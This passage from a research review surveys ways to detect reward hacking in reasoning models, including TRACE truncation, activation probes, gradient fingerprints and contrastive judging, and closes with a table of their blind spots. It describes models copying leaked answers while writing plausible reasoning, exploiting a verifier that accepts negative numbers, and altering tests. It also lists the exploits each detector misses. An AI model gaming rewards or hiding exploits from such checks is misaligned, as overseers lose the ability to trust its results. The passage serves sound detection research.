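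Wang, Joshi and colleagues developed TRACE, a test that cuts a model's reasoning short, forces the model to answer at once, and checks whether the answer would already earn the reward. The test doesn't rely on the content of the reasoning. A model that has copied a leaked answer can give it almost immediately, however much it goes on to write, while one that has to work the answer out should get it only near the end of its reasoning.

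In one problem, the model must work out how many carrots a horse can earn by moving around a chessboard, and the prompt leaks the answer, 0. The trained model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, then contradicted itself and answered 0. This could look like an ordinary correction to a reader.

For math problems, TRACE samples five answers at each point where it cuts off the reasoning and averages their rewards. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the fraction of reasoning kept. The rewards in this example are invented.

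| Reasoning kept | Average reward, worked out | Average reward, copied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| A quarter | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Half | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Three quarters | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The area under straight lines joining the points is 0.275 for the answer the model worked out and 0.975 for the one it copied. Both responses earn the full reward at the end, so they look the same in the training record. TRACE flags a response if its score exceeds the starting model's average, on the assumption that the starting model doesn't use the exploit.

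The test also works on some flawed verifiers. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any negative number, and the model learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of its answer. A judge reading the reasoning found little evidence of the exploit, but the forced answers were negative wherever the reasoning was cut off, so even the earliest ones earned the reward.

Researchers usually measure detectors like this with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that are exploits with the share of exploits that the detector flags, and is 1 for a perfect detector. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics and about 0.6 in code. A judge that read the reasoning scored about 0.7 in mathematics and less than 0.1 in code. When only a quarter of the training problems had leaked answers, TRACE still scored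 above 0.8 in mathematics.

The near-perfect score depends on when TRACE is run. A warning would be most useful in the first steps of training, before the exploit has taken over, but when Wang, Pham and colleagues tried TRACE at that stage, it scored at most 0.53 in mathematics.

### What TRACE misses

On an easy problem, a skilled model may have the answer before it writes anything, and TRACE will then give honest work a high score. The same happens with multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues did not test memorized answers, but a model should also be able to give these immediately, so TRACE could not distinguish them from answers to easy problems. A model that habitually writes more than it needs will score higher on every problem, whether or not it uses an exploit.

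TRACE can also miss an exploit that takes effort to find, such as a way around the tests that a model discovers only after exploring a project. The reward then becomes available only late in the model's reasoning, as it would for an honest solution. A judge may do better in such cases. Wang, Joshi and colleagues made some leaks harder to use by writing the answer as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. A large judge caught these more easily than direct leaks, because the model had to write out the calculation.

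TRACE can also miss ordinary bugs. The function that returns the middle element takes about as much thought to write as a correct median function, so the time at which the reward becomes available does little to distinguish them. Some models also stop writing any reasoning. In one of the coding experiments where this happened, neither TRACE nor the judge had anything to examine.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also suggest using TRACE to discover unknown leaks. They sorted responses into two clusters by score and asked a language model to compare the clusters, and the model identified the leaked problem numbers. But they had already told the model in the prompt that exploits typically came with hints at the beginning of the question, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method could find a leak nobody suspects.

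They warn against using the score as a penalty in training, because a model could learn to hide the exploit until its reasoning is complete.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model's internal activations might reveal an exploit that isn't visible in its text, and Wu and Tang's shortcut direction showed that such a signal can work. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained probes to tell a model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking from one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, then applied the probes to models trained on mixtures of both kinds of data. Across three model families, the probes' classifications matched GPT-4o's judgments of the responses with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.96 for every model trained on hacking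 examples.

The probes run while the model is still writing, so they could in principle stop a response before it is finished. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's.

These results may not carry over to exploits that models discover themselves, because the researchers fine-tuned the exploits into the models instead of letting them emerge through RLVR. The probes also learned to separate two models, so they may have picked up differences unrelated to hacking. Wang, Pham and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from models that had learned through RLVR to use leaked answers, and its F1 score stayed near 0.5.

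A probe can also be unnecessary because a simpler check works as well. In a small experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned through GRPO to copy a wrong answer from its prompt that a faulty checker accepted. A probe separated copied answers from genuine ones almost perfectly, but comparing the answer with the number in the prompt did so perfectly and took almost no computation. When the checker also required several lines of working, the model didn't learn to fake them and became better at arithmetic, so the only exploit that emerged was visible in the output. However, the experiment used a single small model on a simple task, and Wang, Joshi and colleagues' models did learn to hide copied answers behind plausible reasoning.

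*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses probes to track separately whether a model represents a solution as correct and whether it expects the solution to earn reward. The model assesses the same fixed solutions at every checkpoint, so any change comes from the model. If it came to expect reward for a solution it represented as wrong, that would suggest an exploit. An honest bug would not produce this mismatch, because the model would represent the faulty program as correct.

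### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues use gradients in place of activations. For each response, they calculate how the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. They expected responses that rely on a leak to require different changes than responses that solve the problem, even if the text looks similar.

The method adds small trainable components to five of the model's layers, calculates the gradient for those components only, and compresses it to 1,024 numbers, called the fingerprint. A standard algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A reviewer then reads the 16 responses nearest the center of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the exploits. In the experiments, the reviewer was a language model that didn't know what the exploit was.

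On logic questions and code, fingerprints reached an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE. On mathematics problems with leaked answers, they scored 0.77 after five training steps and 0.67 after fifteen, but only 0.16 after twenty. By then, 92% of responses were exploits. The algorithm tends to form clusters of similar size, so it no longer separated the few honest responses from the rest.

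Fingerprints can also help repair a model. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped training partway, sampled new responses that passed, used the fingerprints to remove likely exploits, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. In mathematics, the share of problems the model really solved rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% with TRACE filtering and 32.0% with random selection. In code, the share rose from 19.6% to 23.3% with fingerprints, but fell to about 15% with TRACE and 16% with random selection. None of these models performed as well as one trained without leaks.

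The method requires access to the model's parameters, and the researchers report an average of almost three minutes of computation per response. This is practical for auditing a few hundred responses but not for checking every rollout in a large training run.

### Comparing several attempts

A judge may also find an exploit more easily by comparing it with other attempts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on 517 coding sessions, about half of which contained an exploit. A Claude model generated the sessions, and software engineers checked them. GPT-5.2's detection score, a form of F1, was 45% when it was given one session at a time and 63% when it was given ten at once.

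Claude Opus 4.5 improved even more, by 34 points. On single sessions it never raised a false alarm but missed most of the exploits, which shows why precision alone is a poor measure of a judge.

Comparison worked much better for some exploits than for others. Judges were fairly good at identifying changes to the tests but poor at recognizing exploits that are wrong only in some contexts, such as using information the model was not supposed to have. They also tended to excuse an exploit if the user in the session had accepted the result or the model had openly described what it was doing.

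The benefit shrank as the share of exploits in the set grew. Judges were better at naming the type of exploit when 90% of the sessions were honest than when only 25% were. This is a serious limitation for a group in which every rollout passes, since all of them may use the same exploit and leave the judge nothing to compare it with. Developers could get around this by adding the starting model's responses to the same prompt, provided that model did not already use the exploit. Deshpande and colleagues did not test this, and their sessions came from many different tasks, so their results may not apply directly to real training groups.

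### Choosing a check

Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy for verifier errors against only one kind of error. Only seven of the studies they surveyed had tried a defense against exploits during training. Most of the entries below therefore rest on a few experiments, and some are inferred only from how the check works. A developer who doesn't know what kind of exploit to expect should combine checks that fail in different ways.

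| Check | What it needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring with a stronger verifier | A better check that training has not used | Wrong answers that only the first verifier accepts | Errors both verifiers share, and correct answers the model copied or memorized |
| Renaming objects | A task in which names don't matter | Answers tied to particular names | Ordinary bugs and disabled tests |
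| Changing numbers or wording | New versions with known answers | Memorized answers and outputs written for one test | Exploits that work on every version; brittle skill can look like an exploit |
| Replacing a leaked answer | Knowledge of where the leak is | Copying from the prompt | Leaks nobody suspects |
| Impossible tasks | Tests that contradict the description | Changed tests and special cases for them | Honest bugs, and cheating that occurs only on solvable tasks |
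| Reading the reasoning | Written reasoning and a capable judge | Exploits the model describes or has to work through | Shortcuts the text leaves out or explains away |
| TRACE | The ability to cut reasoning short, and a starting model without the exploit | Shortcuts that make the reward available early | Exploits that take effort; easy problems can cause false alarms |
| Probes | Activations and labeled examples | Exploits similar to the examples | Unfamiliar exploits, and bugs the model doesn't recognize |
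| Gradient fingerprints | The model's parameters and about 32 reviewed responses | Hidden use of leaks, and guessing | Exploits that appear in nearly every response |
| Comparing attempts | Several attempts, some of them honest | Changes to tests, and other visible tampering | Exploits that depend on context or appear in most attempts |
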